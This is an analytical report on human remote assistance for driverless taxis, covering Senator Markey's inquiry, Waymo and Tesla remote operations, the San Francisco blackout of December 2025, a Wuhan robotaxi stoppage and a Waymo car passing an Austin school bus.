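Markey compared remote operators to aircraft dispatchers, who plan flights with the captain from the ground. Dispatchers are regulated, but no federal standard requires remote operators to be sober at work. McNamara, Waymo's head of operations and a former naval aviator, replied that a dispatcher follows a flight throughout, while a Waymo agent responds to a request from one car and moves on. That difference doesn't obviously justify lighter rules, because a Waymo agent has only seconds to notice a mistake, compared with hours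 for a dispatcher.

A day after sending the letters, Markey questioned industry executives at a Senate hearing. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed there that some of the company's remote assistants work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Aurora and Waymo answered the letters on 17 February, four other companies on 3 March, and Tesla on 26 March.

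### The answers compared

The table combines information from the seven letters with figures that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey obtained in follow-up correspondence. Every company withheld the rate at which its vehicles request help, and none attached its internal rules. The last column lists other missing information.

| Company | Remote work allowed | Staff location | Driving licence | One-way latency | Shift | Also withheld |
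|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Assistance | Texas, Pennsylvania | US | Withheld | 12 hours | Staff numbers, incidents |
| May Mobility | Assistance | Michigan | US | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | 8¼ hours, including 80 minutes of breaks | Staff numbers, incidents |
| Motional | Assistance | Nevada | US, with exceptions for disability | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Withheld | Staff numbers |
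| Nuro | Assistance | US, sites withheld | US | 200 ms | Withheld | Staff numbers, near misses |
| Tesla | Assistance, and driving at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | US, held for 3 years | Withheld | 8½ hours, including an hour of breaks | Staff numbers, incidents |
| Waymo | Assistance, plus a 2 mph tool used only in training | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | US or Philippine | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | 9 hours | Incidents, worst-case latency |
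| Zoox | Assistance and some monitoring | US, sites withheld | US | At worst 333 ms, average withheld | Withheld | Staff numbers, near misses |

The latency figures cover less than Markey asked for. He wanted the time from a vehicle's request until a person started dealing with it, and from that person's answer until the vehicle acted. The first includes any wait for a free operator. Waymo came closest to answering, with its "matter of seconds". Motional assesses its staff partly on how long they take to connect and to resolve a request, so it must have the figures, but it didn't supply them.

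Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 dealt with unusual stationary obstacles, and that the share was about 6% by 2026. These percentages alone don't show whether the total number of interactions fell. It would have fallen by 89% if other kinds of request stayed equally common, but it could also have stayed the same if those requests became 9.4 times as common. A large fall is more plausible because Motional's cars have become better at changing lanes around obstacles.

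Zoox gave the most useful answer about workload. It said it tracks in real time how busy its remote staff are, and if they get too busy it can transfer requests to another centre, call in more staff or make fewer robotaxis available. The last measure is the most interesting because it limits the fleet to what the people on duty can support.

Zoox was less clear about whether its remote staff are supposed to watch the cars. It wrote that they monitor the fleet, and in the next sentence that they are not "in the loop" until a car requests help. If someone were injured after a car got into trouble without requesting help, their lawyer and Zoox would cite different sentences to argue over whether staff should have been watching.

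Working conditions vary widely. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, averaging 42 hours a week. May Mobility's staff work only in the daytime and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes at the desk, which looks better suited to a job that requires concentration. But Aurora's trucks run all night, and it gives specialists time off if they report fatigue.

The companies also check sobriety in different ways. May Mobility asks staff before each shift whether they are rested and sober, and a manager looks them over. Waymo tests a random 45% of its agents for drugs and alcohol every three months. If each draw is independent, about one agent in 11 would go a year without a test. In a negligence case, a court might compare a company's precautions like these with those of its competitors.

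### Waymo's agents

Waymo runs the largest of these services, and its letter was the most detailed. About 70 agents are on duty at any time, and in February they supported a fleet of just over 3,000 cars. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes roughly 300 people working 40-hour weeks.

Half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines, where outside vendors oversee them under Waymo's supervision. That could complicate a vicarious liability claim.

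Only American staff handle Waymo's emergencies. They belong to an Event Response Team of the most experienced agents, who respond to collisions, talk to police and passengers, and arrange towing. The team also has a tool to get a stopped car off a fast road and fully onto the shoulder. It moves the car forward a short distance at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. McNamara wrote in February that Waymo had used it only in training. Using it on a real trip would weaken Waymo's claim that it has never driven a car remotely.

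When a Waymo car detects a collision, it sends staff an alert that should arrive in about a tenth of a second, but it is designed to pull over whether or not anyone confirms the collision. Pulling over is usually sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause a second crash. But Cruise's taxi dragged the pedestrian underneath it while pulling over automatically, and McNamara didn't explain how a Waymo car makes sure that nobody is underneath before it moves.

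Markey and Waymo disagreed about whether it matters that some agents are overseas. McNamara argued that physical distance matters much less than the route through the network, and pointed out that the American centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. Markey's office replied that the extra 100 milliseconds of latency for overseas staff undermined this argument.

Both are partly right. Light in optical fibre takes about 55 milliseconds to cover the 11,000 kilometres between the Philippines and California, so distance probably accounts for around half the extra delay. But an extra tenth of a second hardly matters for an answer that takes several seconds.

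Markey's office also objected that the agents in the Philippines hold Philippine driving licences. Waymo trains them in American road rules, requires good English, and makes all agents recertify every six months. An American licence is a fairly weak guarantee by comparison, since it shows only that someone once passed a test in one state. Interiano gives a better reason for Aurora's licence rule, which is that it lets the company check applicants' driving records.

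A more direct test would compare how often agents abroad and agents in the United States give wrong answers. Waymo measures its agents' correctness, so it could do this, although the two groups do somewhat different work. McNamara's letter included no such comparison.

Waymo's best outside evidence is a 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD, a German certification company. The auditors spent several days at one of the centres, examined the training, and considered whether the agents' work was assistance rather than remote driving. They confirmed that Waymo followed AVSC's 2023 best practice.

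This is good evidence for Waymo's claim that its agents don't drive. It is weaker evidence that their advice is safe, because the best practice treats assistance as not safety-critical, and an auditor can confirm that a company follows the practice without measuring how often its agents are wrong.

### One agent for every 43 cars

Dividing Waymo's 3,000 cars by 70 agents gives about 43 cars per agent. This ratio doesn't show that each agent watches 43 cars, although Axios's description of the agents as "overseeing" the fleet might suggest that. It also doesn't show that the cars hardly ever need help.

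Waymo's ratio of cars to remote agents is weak evidence of how autonomous its cars are. Its 70 agents could be mostly idle or close to their limit, depending on how often cars ask for help and how long each request takes, which are both undisclosed. Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, two to three times Waymo's staffing per car, but this doesn't show that Waymo's software is better by the same factor. Cruise may have kept more people in reserve, or its requests may have taken longer to handle.

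The ratio also does not show that supervision is weak. It would be alarming if each agent had to watch 43 cars for trouble, but Waymo's agents wait for cars to request help. Doubling the number of agents would shorten any queue, but it would not help if a car failed to send a request.

The 43 cars per agent also include some that aren't in traffic. If Waymo's cars average 12 mph, the speed assumed earlier for Cruise, its weekly mileage implies that about 2,000 cars are moving at any moment, or 28 per agent. The rest may be charging, parked or picking someone up.

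Waymo's fleet has grown since February. In *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, DiMauro (2026) put it at 4,000 cars in October and reported a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. In *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Stumpf (2026) adds a reported target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 and says Waymo provides more than half a million paid rides a week. The latest available staffing figure is still the 70 agents from February.

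| Waymo's fleet | Cars per agent if 70 are on duty | Agents on duty needed for 1 to 43 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (February 2026) | 43 | 70 |
| 4,000 (October 2026) | 57 | 93 |
| 8,000 (target for the end of 2026) | 114 | 187 |
| 20,000 (target for the end of 2027) | 286 | 467 |

McNamara says requests per mile have fallen and will keep falling, so Waymo probably won't need 467 agents at once. But for 70 agents to support 20,000 cars without becoming busier, each car would have to take up 85% less of their time than in February. Waymo will more likely end up somewhere between the two columns. If the ratio reached one agent per 100 cars, an outsider couldn't tell whether the cars had improved or the agents had become overworked.

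### Tesla's remote drivers

Stumpf also writes that Waymo needs teleoperators to steer its cars remotely when the cars cause a traffic jam, but Waymo told Markey that it doesn't steer cars remotely. Stumpf's description fits Tesla better.

According to Tesla's letter, its remote operators, all of them Tesla employees, can advise the car, change its path or destination, restart its systems, or move it a short way forwards or backwards. If nothing else works, they may drive it themselves.

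An operator can take control only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less, according to one passage in Tesla's letter. Another passage requires the car to be stationary. The software must check the connection and the car's condition before it grants access, and it then limits the speed to 10 mph. Tesla says it allows this so that an operator can move a badly placed car at once, without waiting for a firefighter or a Tesla employee to reach it. That is useful if the car is blocking a junction.

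Latency matters more for Tesla than for the other six companies because its operators sometimes drive, yet Tesla gave no latency figure. At 10 mph, a car would travel 2.2 metres during a round-trip delay of 500 milliseconds (250 each way).

Tesla also didn't answer Markey's question about crashes involving remote operators, although two had already happened in Austin. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes both. In July 2025, a car wouldn't move forward and the safety monitor on board asked for help. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 mph.

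Neither car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Both operators stayed within the 10 mph limit, which probably reduced the damage but didn't prevent the crashes.

The public learned about the remote operators' role in these crashes only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting the descriptions in its reports to NHTSA. That month in Houston, an operator getting a car out of a dead-end street drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

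Motorhead (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a post on a blog critical of Tesla, that the count had risen to five by late November. Motorhead found no crash in which a remote operator was driving among more than 2,700 reports filed by Waymo and Zoox since 2021.

Tesla's robotaxis had 43 reported crashes between July 2025 and September 2026, and remote operators were driving in about 12% of them. That share is a better basis for argument than Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. The observation is bound to be true, because an intervention that ends well doesn't produce a crash report.

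If direct control is as rare, brief and slow as Tesla says, it must make up a tiny share of the fleet's mileage. Either direct control is much riskier per mile than the software's driving, or Tesla uses it more often than "rare cases" suggests. Some extra risk is unavoidable because operators take over in awkward places where the software could not continue. Tesla could largely settle the question by publishing how often and how far its operators drive.

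Someone hurt in one of these crashes would have a simpler negligence claim than most people injured by a robot, because a Tesla employee was steering. But Motorhead reports that Tesla listed its automated driving system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes, and in two of them left the remote operator out of the driver field. A claimant who relied on those fields might sue over a software defect instead of the operator's mistake.

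Remote driving may become more important to Tesla as its service grows. By September 2026, the company was offering rides in Austin and five other cities in Texas and Florida, according to Fortune (2026). On 3 September, it put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. These cars have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), so an employee sent to rescue one may not be able to drive it away.

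Tesla hasn't said how many remote operators it has, so nobody outside the company can calculate a staffing ratio to compare with Waymo's. The size of its fleet is also uncertain. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates 1,000 Tesla robotaxis, while tracking data that Electrek cited in July showed only about 26 active in Austin, Dallas and Houston.

### The dispute over the missing number

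The companies' most common reason for withholding the request rate was commercial secrecy. Waymo argued that disclosing the rate would show competitors at home and abroad its engineering progress and expansion plans. That is believable, since a rival that saw the rate halve in six months would learn something valuable. Nuro also cited security and privacy, which are good reasons not to publish the details of a network but poor ones for withholding the number of requests per mile.

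May Mobility argued that the figures would mislead because companies don't count requests in the same way. Senator Markey's letter contains an example. It cites a former Waymo operator who told Reuters in 2021 of having to "disengage" the software and intervene about 30 times a day, although Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles during 2020. Markey's office said the reason for the discrepancy was unclear. The two figures may well count different things, because California's reports cover only disengagements that follow a technical failure or are needed for safety. But inconsistent counting doesn't justify keeping the figures secret, because a regulator could write a common definition.

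McNamara similarly argued that the raw number of requests from Waymo's cars isn't material, because the cars resolve the "vast majority" of them before an agent answers. If the cars resolved nine requests in ten, for instance, a car that sent one every 5 miles would get a human answer only every 50 miles. However, Markey had also asked for the proportion of sessions in which a person's input changed the car's plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, although it would exclude the requests McNamara considers unimportant.

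All seven companies also told Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice. If so, it would matter less how often staff give such advice. Waymo cited a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. But the software can't reliably check answers about a scene it has failed to interpret. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it a wrong answer.

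The companies didn't make the better argument against publishing the rate on its own. If the public came to see a low rate as a sign of quality, developers would be tempted to make their software request help less often. Koopman's worry about remote assistance is that a car will keep driving when it should have requested help. A published rate would therefore need to come with the number of wrong answers and with crashes in which the car never requested help.

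Markey argues that disclosure is needed because companies promise to remove human error from driving while depending on people whose work the public can't assess. He considers Tesla's silence especially worrying because its operators can drive the cars and it has sold a system called "Full Self-Driving" that needs constant human supervision.

Markey's case for needing the figure is more persuasive than his view of what it would show. He thinks frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. It would undermine a claim that the cars rarely need people, but it wouldn't by itself disqualify them from Level 4.

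Markey and the companies may be closer to agreement than they appear in the letters. Aurora offered a private briefing, Tesla offered to discuss other ways of addressing Markey's concerns, and Waymo objected to disclosing its figures in a letter that might be published without legal protection. NHTSA could collect the numbers confidentially under one definition and publish industry totals, although passengers would learn little about any one company from them. When the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) released the answers on 31 March, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote operators and said he was drafting a law requiring companies to report on it.

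## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025: too many requests at once

Waymo's remote agents take seconds on average to answer a car's request, but on the evening of 20 December 2025 they took much longer. A substation fire had cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers there, and many traffic lights were out. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, and some got in the way of an ambulance and firefighters.

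The table combines times that Waymo (2026) gave the CPUC with those in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). SFMTA, the city's transport agency, filed the comments for itself and for the police, fire and emergency departments. The mayor's messages come from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

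| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for help rise far above normal and answers slow down |
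| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for 7th and Natoma Streets, and a stalled Waymo car stops it on the way |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire off Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the blocked fire engine |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stuck driverless cars than at any other time that day |
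| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana tells Lurie that all cars have pulled over or are heading back to base |
| Sunday afternoon | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Lurie later said he had phoned Mawakana and asked Waymo to get its cars off the road immediately. The published messages don't show whether they spoke before or after the suspension.

### One cause, hundreds of cars

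Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the car also sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the company introduced this check early in its deployment and that the check had worked in smaller outages.

Hundreds of cars requested remote help at about the same time, all because of the blackout. As answers slowed, cars waited longer at junctions and traffic built up behind them. A jammed junction is harder for a car to interpret than a clear one, so the delays probably led to more requests. Some cars might also have been blocked by the time they got permission to cross, and had to send another request.

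Some of the vehicles stuck behind Waymo's cars were other Waymo cars. Sam Gebler, president of the firefighters' union, said in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) that the cars travel in a long line, and if the first doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights".

The backlog can't explain every stopped car, because the one at the substation was already blocking traffic at 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge that Waymo describes.

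### Counting the stops

Waymo reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. They had 1,593 stoppages, an average of almost two per car. The CPUC defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, confused stops with cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled.

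The total could overstate the problem, because Waymo says it includes cars held up by ordinary congestion. But even if each stop lasted only the two-minute minimum, the stops would add up to 53 hours.

More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, including any cases where an agent had told it to go. In the remaining cases, up to 64, somebody had to fetch the car. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside crews or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and first responders had moved two (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026), but the city's records show first responders moving stalled cars in at least four incidents.

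SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. The agency considers these figures a large undercount because its staff were too busy to write everything down.

### Too few agents or too many questions

Waymo hasn't disclosed how many requests its cars sent that day, but it has said that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. If every crossing had needed an answer, and each answer had taken the 20 seconds assumed in the earlier staffing examples, agents would have had about 39 hours of work. The 70 agents Waymo normally has on duty could have done that in just over half an hour, but they also had to serve other cities.

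A simple shortage of agents is therefore not a very convincing explanation unless the requests came in a sudden burst or took far longer than usual to answer. The overload began around sunset, and a crowded, unlit junction may well take a minute or more to assess on a screen. Perhaps only some agents were certified to answer, or the software distributed the requests badly. Waymo could settle this by publishing hourly request counts and waiting times.

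At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected to relying on operators in the Philippines during an emergency. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, replied that their location had made no difference. He is probably right about the backlog, since an extra tenth of a second on the connection can't create a queue of several minutes.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended the cars, telling the San Francisco Chronicle that the jams could have cleared if the cars had been free to proceed without the extra check. This is plausible because the check created the queue. But the software requests a check in uncertain situations, and Waymo hasn't disclosed how often agents tell a car to stay where it is. If agents did so for one in 100 requests, dropping the check for 1,000 requests would send ten cars into a junction at the wrong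 time.

### No plan for a citywide event

Philip Koopman told Fortune that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems.

The timeline supports him. Waymo knew by 3 p.m., two hours before the surge, that the blackout was serious enough to affect its own buildings. At 4 p.m., it was still telling the Chronicle that it was serving the city. It did not suspend the service until almost an hour after requests began to pile up.

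According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's incident response manager, Sam Cooper, told the hearing that the company did not immediately cancel trips and pause the service because its protocol was to get riders safely to their destinations. Waymo also found that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. These are understandable reasons for not abandoning passengers, but Waymo could have stopped accepting new riders while it finished the trips in progress.

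The suspension was also less effective because it came late. A car without a passenger still has to cross dark junctions to get back to its depot, and most of the city's reports came in after 5:55 p.m. Stopping at 3 p.m. would have taken many cars off the road while they could still move.

Dispatchers had struggled to get help from Waymo before, although the company described the blackout as a "novel challenge". On 8 June 2025, during another city emergency, they called its hotline for first responders five times without getting effective help, and the company dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. During the blackout on 20 December, dispatchers made 31 calls totalling two hours and 36 minutes. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

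The hotline failure made the backlog more harmful because dispatchers knew which stalled car was blocking an ambulance but couldn't quickly reach anyone at Waymo who could move that car before the others.

### One fleet handled car by car

Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggested a different weakness before Waymo had published its explanation. He suspected that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. He also noticed in the pictures that robotaxis were blocking each other. Clearing such a jam requires freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

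Waymo's later changes suggest that Smith was at least partly right. The company can now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives cars there the reason for the dark signals and reduces the number of requests they send. Before this, hundreds of cars could each send a request about the same blackout. A human taxi dispatcher would have told all the drivers about it after the first few calls.

Smith also said the cars might have lost their wireless connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut affected mobile networks, but Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog.

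The blackout also bears on whether the cars qualify as Level 4. In Smith's view, a car is arguably only Level 3 if it pauses in a live lane to wait for assistance where a human driver wouldn't. SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition accepts a stop in the lane, and Smith has spent four years trying to add a stricter minimum. His proposal makes sense for a large fleet because dozens of cars stopping in their lanes for the same reason can close a street, even if one car doing so may be an acceptable risk.

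### The changes and the Fourth of July

Waymo told the CPUC that, besides the blackout marking, it had added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. At the hearing, its representatives also described more training for hotline staff, better surge staffing and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. They did not give the number of extra staff or promise to connect the fire department's "avoid the area" messages directly to the cars' software.

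On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to the north of San Francisco for fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, and dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic. KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026) shows more than 30 of them in the event's only parking area. Some ran out of charge while idling, and tow trucks had to remove them. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) describes a long line of stalled Waymo cars blocking Edie Road, a key connection in the Presidio park beside the bridge.

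Waymo was only one of the causes. The city's transport agency admitted that its system could not handle the crowd, and Rafael Mandelman, president of the Board of Supervisors, called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things". Uber, which competes with Waymo, blamed it for obstructing key roads and told supervisors that 66% of Uber drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph or less at 9 p.m. Those speeds show how bad the jam was, but they don't establish who caused it.

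The gridlock at the fireworks is some evidence against Waymo's broader promise to manage emergencies earlier. Lurie wrote to the state that the cars were already struggling before the fireworks began, which should have given Waymo time to keep more of its cars away. Letting cars run out of charge in a place with few exits is also a failure of fleet planning, much like the one Koopman described in December. The gridlock is not evidence that the blackout marking failed, because the marking was a fix for dark traffic lights and a fireworks crowd doesn't test that.

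It is unclear what part the remote agents played in the July gridlock. Many people in the area lost phone service, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Koopman told the station that a car without a connection can't get help, and that a few dozen assistants can't free 100 cars at once. Waymo refused to disclose how many cars had trouble. Some may have been waiting for an agent, while others were stuck behind other traffic.

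### A mass stoppage in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan, many of them in the middle of the road. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu with more than 1,000 cars in the city. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that police blamed a "system failure", but does not explain what failed. Caixin Global (2026) reports minor collisions but no injuries.

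One passenger's screen displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came, according to The Republic. Another passenger, surnamed Lu, told City News Service (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*) that he had spent nearly two hours in a car on a ring road with lorries speeding past on both sides. His video showed the car's emergency line repeatedly disconnecting.

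In San Francisco, most cars could still drive and needed only an answer from a remote agent, so more agents or fewer questions would have helped. In the Wuhan stoppage, the system itself had apparently failed, and a remote agent can do little for a car that can't move. In both cities, the company's support suited scattered breakdowns and was overwhelmed when many cars stopped at once.

### What regulators did

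San Francisco can't regulate driverless taxis, because California leaves that to the CPUC and the DMV. At a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo refused to disclose the number of stoppages, calling it a trade secret. Three weeks later it published the figure voluntarily, but reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future.

SFMTA asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, joint exercises with city agencies, and data on where and how long cars stop. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, similarly wanted extra permit requirements for large fleets, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Cummings also called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations. Tying the rules to fleet size makes sense because a shared failure does more damage in a larger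 fleet.

AB 1777, a state law passed in 2024, gave companies until 1 July 2026 to set up a hotline that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds. The rule addresses one of the clearest failures during the blackout, but it doesn't limit how long a car may wait for an agent.

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Later that month, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards for emergencies, with Lurie's support (Pho 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). Waymo kept expanding, and on 14 August the CPUC approved an updated passenger safety plan that the company needed for a larger service area and a new vehicle.

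### Who bore the costs

Waymo lost about a day of fares and paid to retrieve its cars. The city paid for the dispatchers' time on hold and for the firefighters who moved cars, on a day when the fire department received 58% more calls than usual. Firefighters may first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car, and then drive it if the company's staff can't move it. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, said this turned first responders into "default roadside assistance". Smith calls their work a subsidy to the industry. Waymo agreed at the hearing that companies rely too much on first responders, but the published accounts mention no payment to the city.

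The patient waiting for the ambulance may have been harmed most, although the city has not disclosed what happened to them. If the delay made their condition worse, a claim based on any one agent's negligence would be weak, because the agents were busy handling requests from other cars. A claim against Waymo itself for keeping too many cars on the road would be stronger, but the patient would still have to prove that Waymo owed them a duty of care and that an earlier arrival would have made a difference. The unanswered hotline calls in June 2025 would help show that the company could have foreseen the problem.

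## The Austin school bus case of January 2026: a wrong answer from a remote worker

On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo remote agent gave a car the wrong answer to a question, and the car drove past a school bus that was picking up children. The car hit nobody. The agent had answered in time, unlike Waymo's agents during the San Francisco blackout, who answered too late. The mistake is unusually well documented because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, has published both the question and the answer.

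### Six vehicles pass the bus

At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, hinged stop signs on the driver's side, were out. The street has no median, so drivers in both directions had to stop.

According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed.

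The Waymo car was approaching the school bus from the opposite direction, with two lanes between them, so the overtaking cars may have briefly blocked its cameras' view of the stop arms. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) incorrectly says the car stopped behind the bus.

*NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that those cars also prompted the question. That is plausible, since traffic moving past a bus suggests that its signals are off, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. The moving traffic could have misled the agent too.

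### The earlier violations and the recall

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, one stopped beside a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened a federal investigation that October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November (Fox 7 Austin, *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*).

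In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a rule that cars should not hold up "priority vehicles", which include school buses. After a software release in August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. The Austin school district's head of transport gave a similar account to School Transportation News, saying that the cars treated a bus like a stop sign.

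Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations, so at least seven of those either led to no citation or had another cause.

Waymo installed new software between 5 and 17 November. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the school district's lawyers, complained of five violations that happened after Waymo announced the fix on 5 November. In one, a car drove past a bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. All five happened by 14 November, when some cars may not yet have had the update, so they are weak evidence that the update failed.

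The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Topka of NHTSA asked the company whether it would comply. Waymo refused. It believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

The violations after 17 November are harder to excuse. The AI Incident Database includes one on 1 December, and the NTSB knows of another on 14 January, two days after the wrong answer. By late January the district's total was 23 according to Education Week (2026) and 24 according to School Transportation News. The rate fell from about 1.5 a week to about one every two weeks, though that period included the holidays. The update probably helped, but it didn't stop the violations.

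Human drivers illegally pass Austin's school buses far more often in total than Waymo's cars do. The district records a little over 7,000 violations a year, and Waymo's 24 in roughly half a school year would be about 0.7% of the violations in that period. Waymo's cars therefore did worse than average unless they made up at least one in 150 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* roughly estimates that they are perhaps ten times worse than human drivers, which would be right if they made up about one in 1,500 of those vehicles.

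### Where the investigations stand

The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January and later added an incident from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028. Waymo will not be required to follow any recommendations in the report.

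On 6 November 2026 NHTSA, which can force a recall, replaced its first investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 cars. A recall query reviews whether a recall fixed the defect. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

That may make the update look worse than it was, because the period after it lasted almost a year, compared with about three months of the school year before it, and Waymo's fleet grew in the meantime. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents isn't public. But if NHTSA counted all 19 of Austin's early violations, there must have been at least 20 later ones, many more than Austin had reported by March.

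Waymo says it has received no citations since March. This is mildly encouraging, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and Koopman points out that Austin's record is so full because its buses carry cameras. In Atlanta, detecting a violation depends on someone seeing the car.

The query will also examine what caused the later incidents. A wrong answer from an agent is a different fault from the one in the recall. Even if the software no longer drives off by itself, it could still do so when an agent gives it the wrong information.

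### A two-part question with a one-word answer

The question on East Oltorf Street covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so "No" could mean some other kind of bus or a school bus with its lights off. Waymo hasn't disclosed whether the agent could choose "can't tell", or whether the screen showed that "No" would send the car past the bus. Someone who thinks they are labelling a picture may take less care than someone who knows they are giving permission to drive.

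Yes-or-no questions are quick to answer, and participants in Colley and colleagues' roadworks experiment found it much easier to pick one of the software's suggestions than to draw a path. A car also needs some way to get past a school bus that has broken down with its lights flashing.

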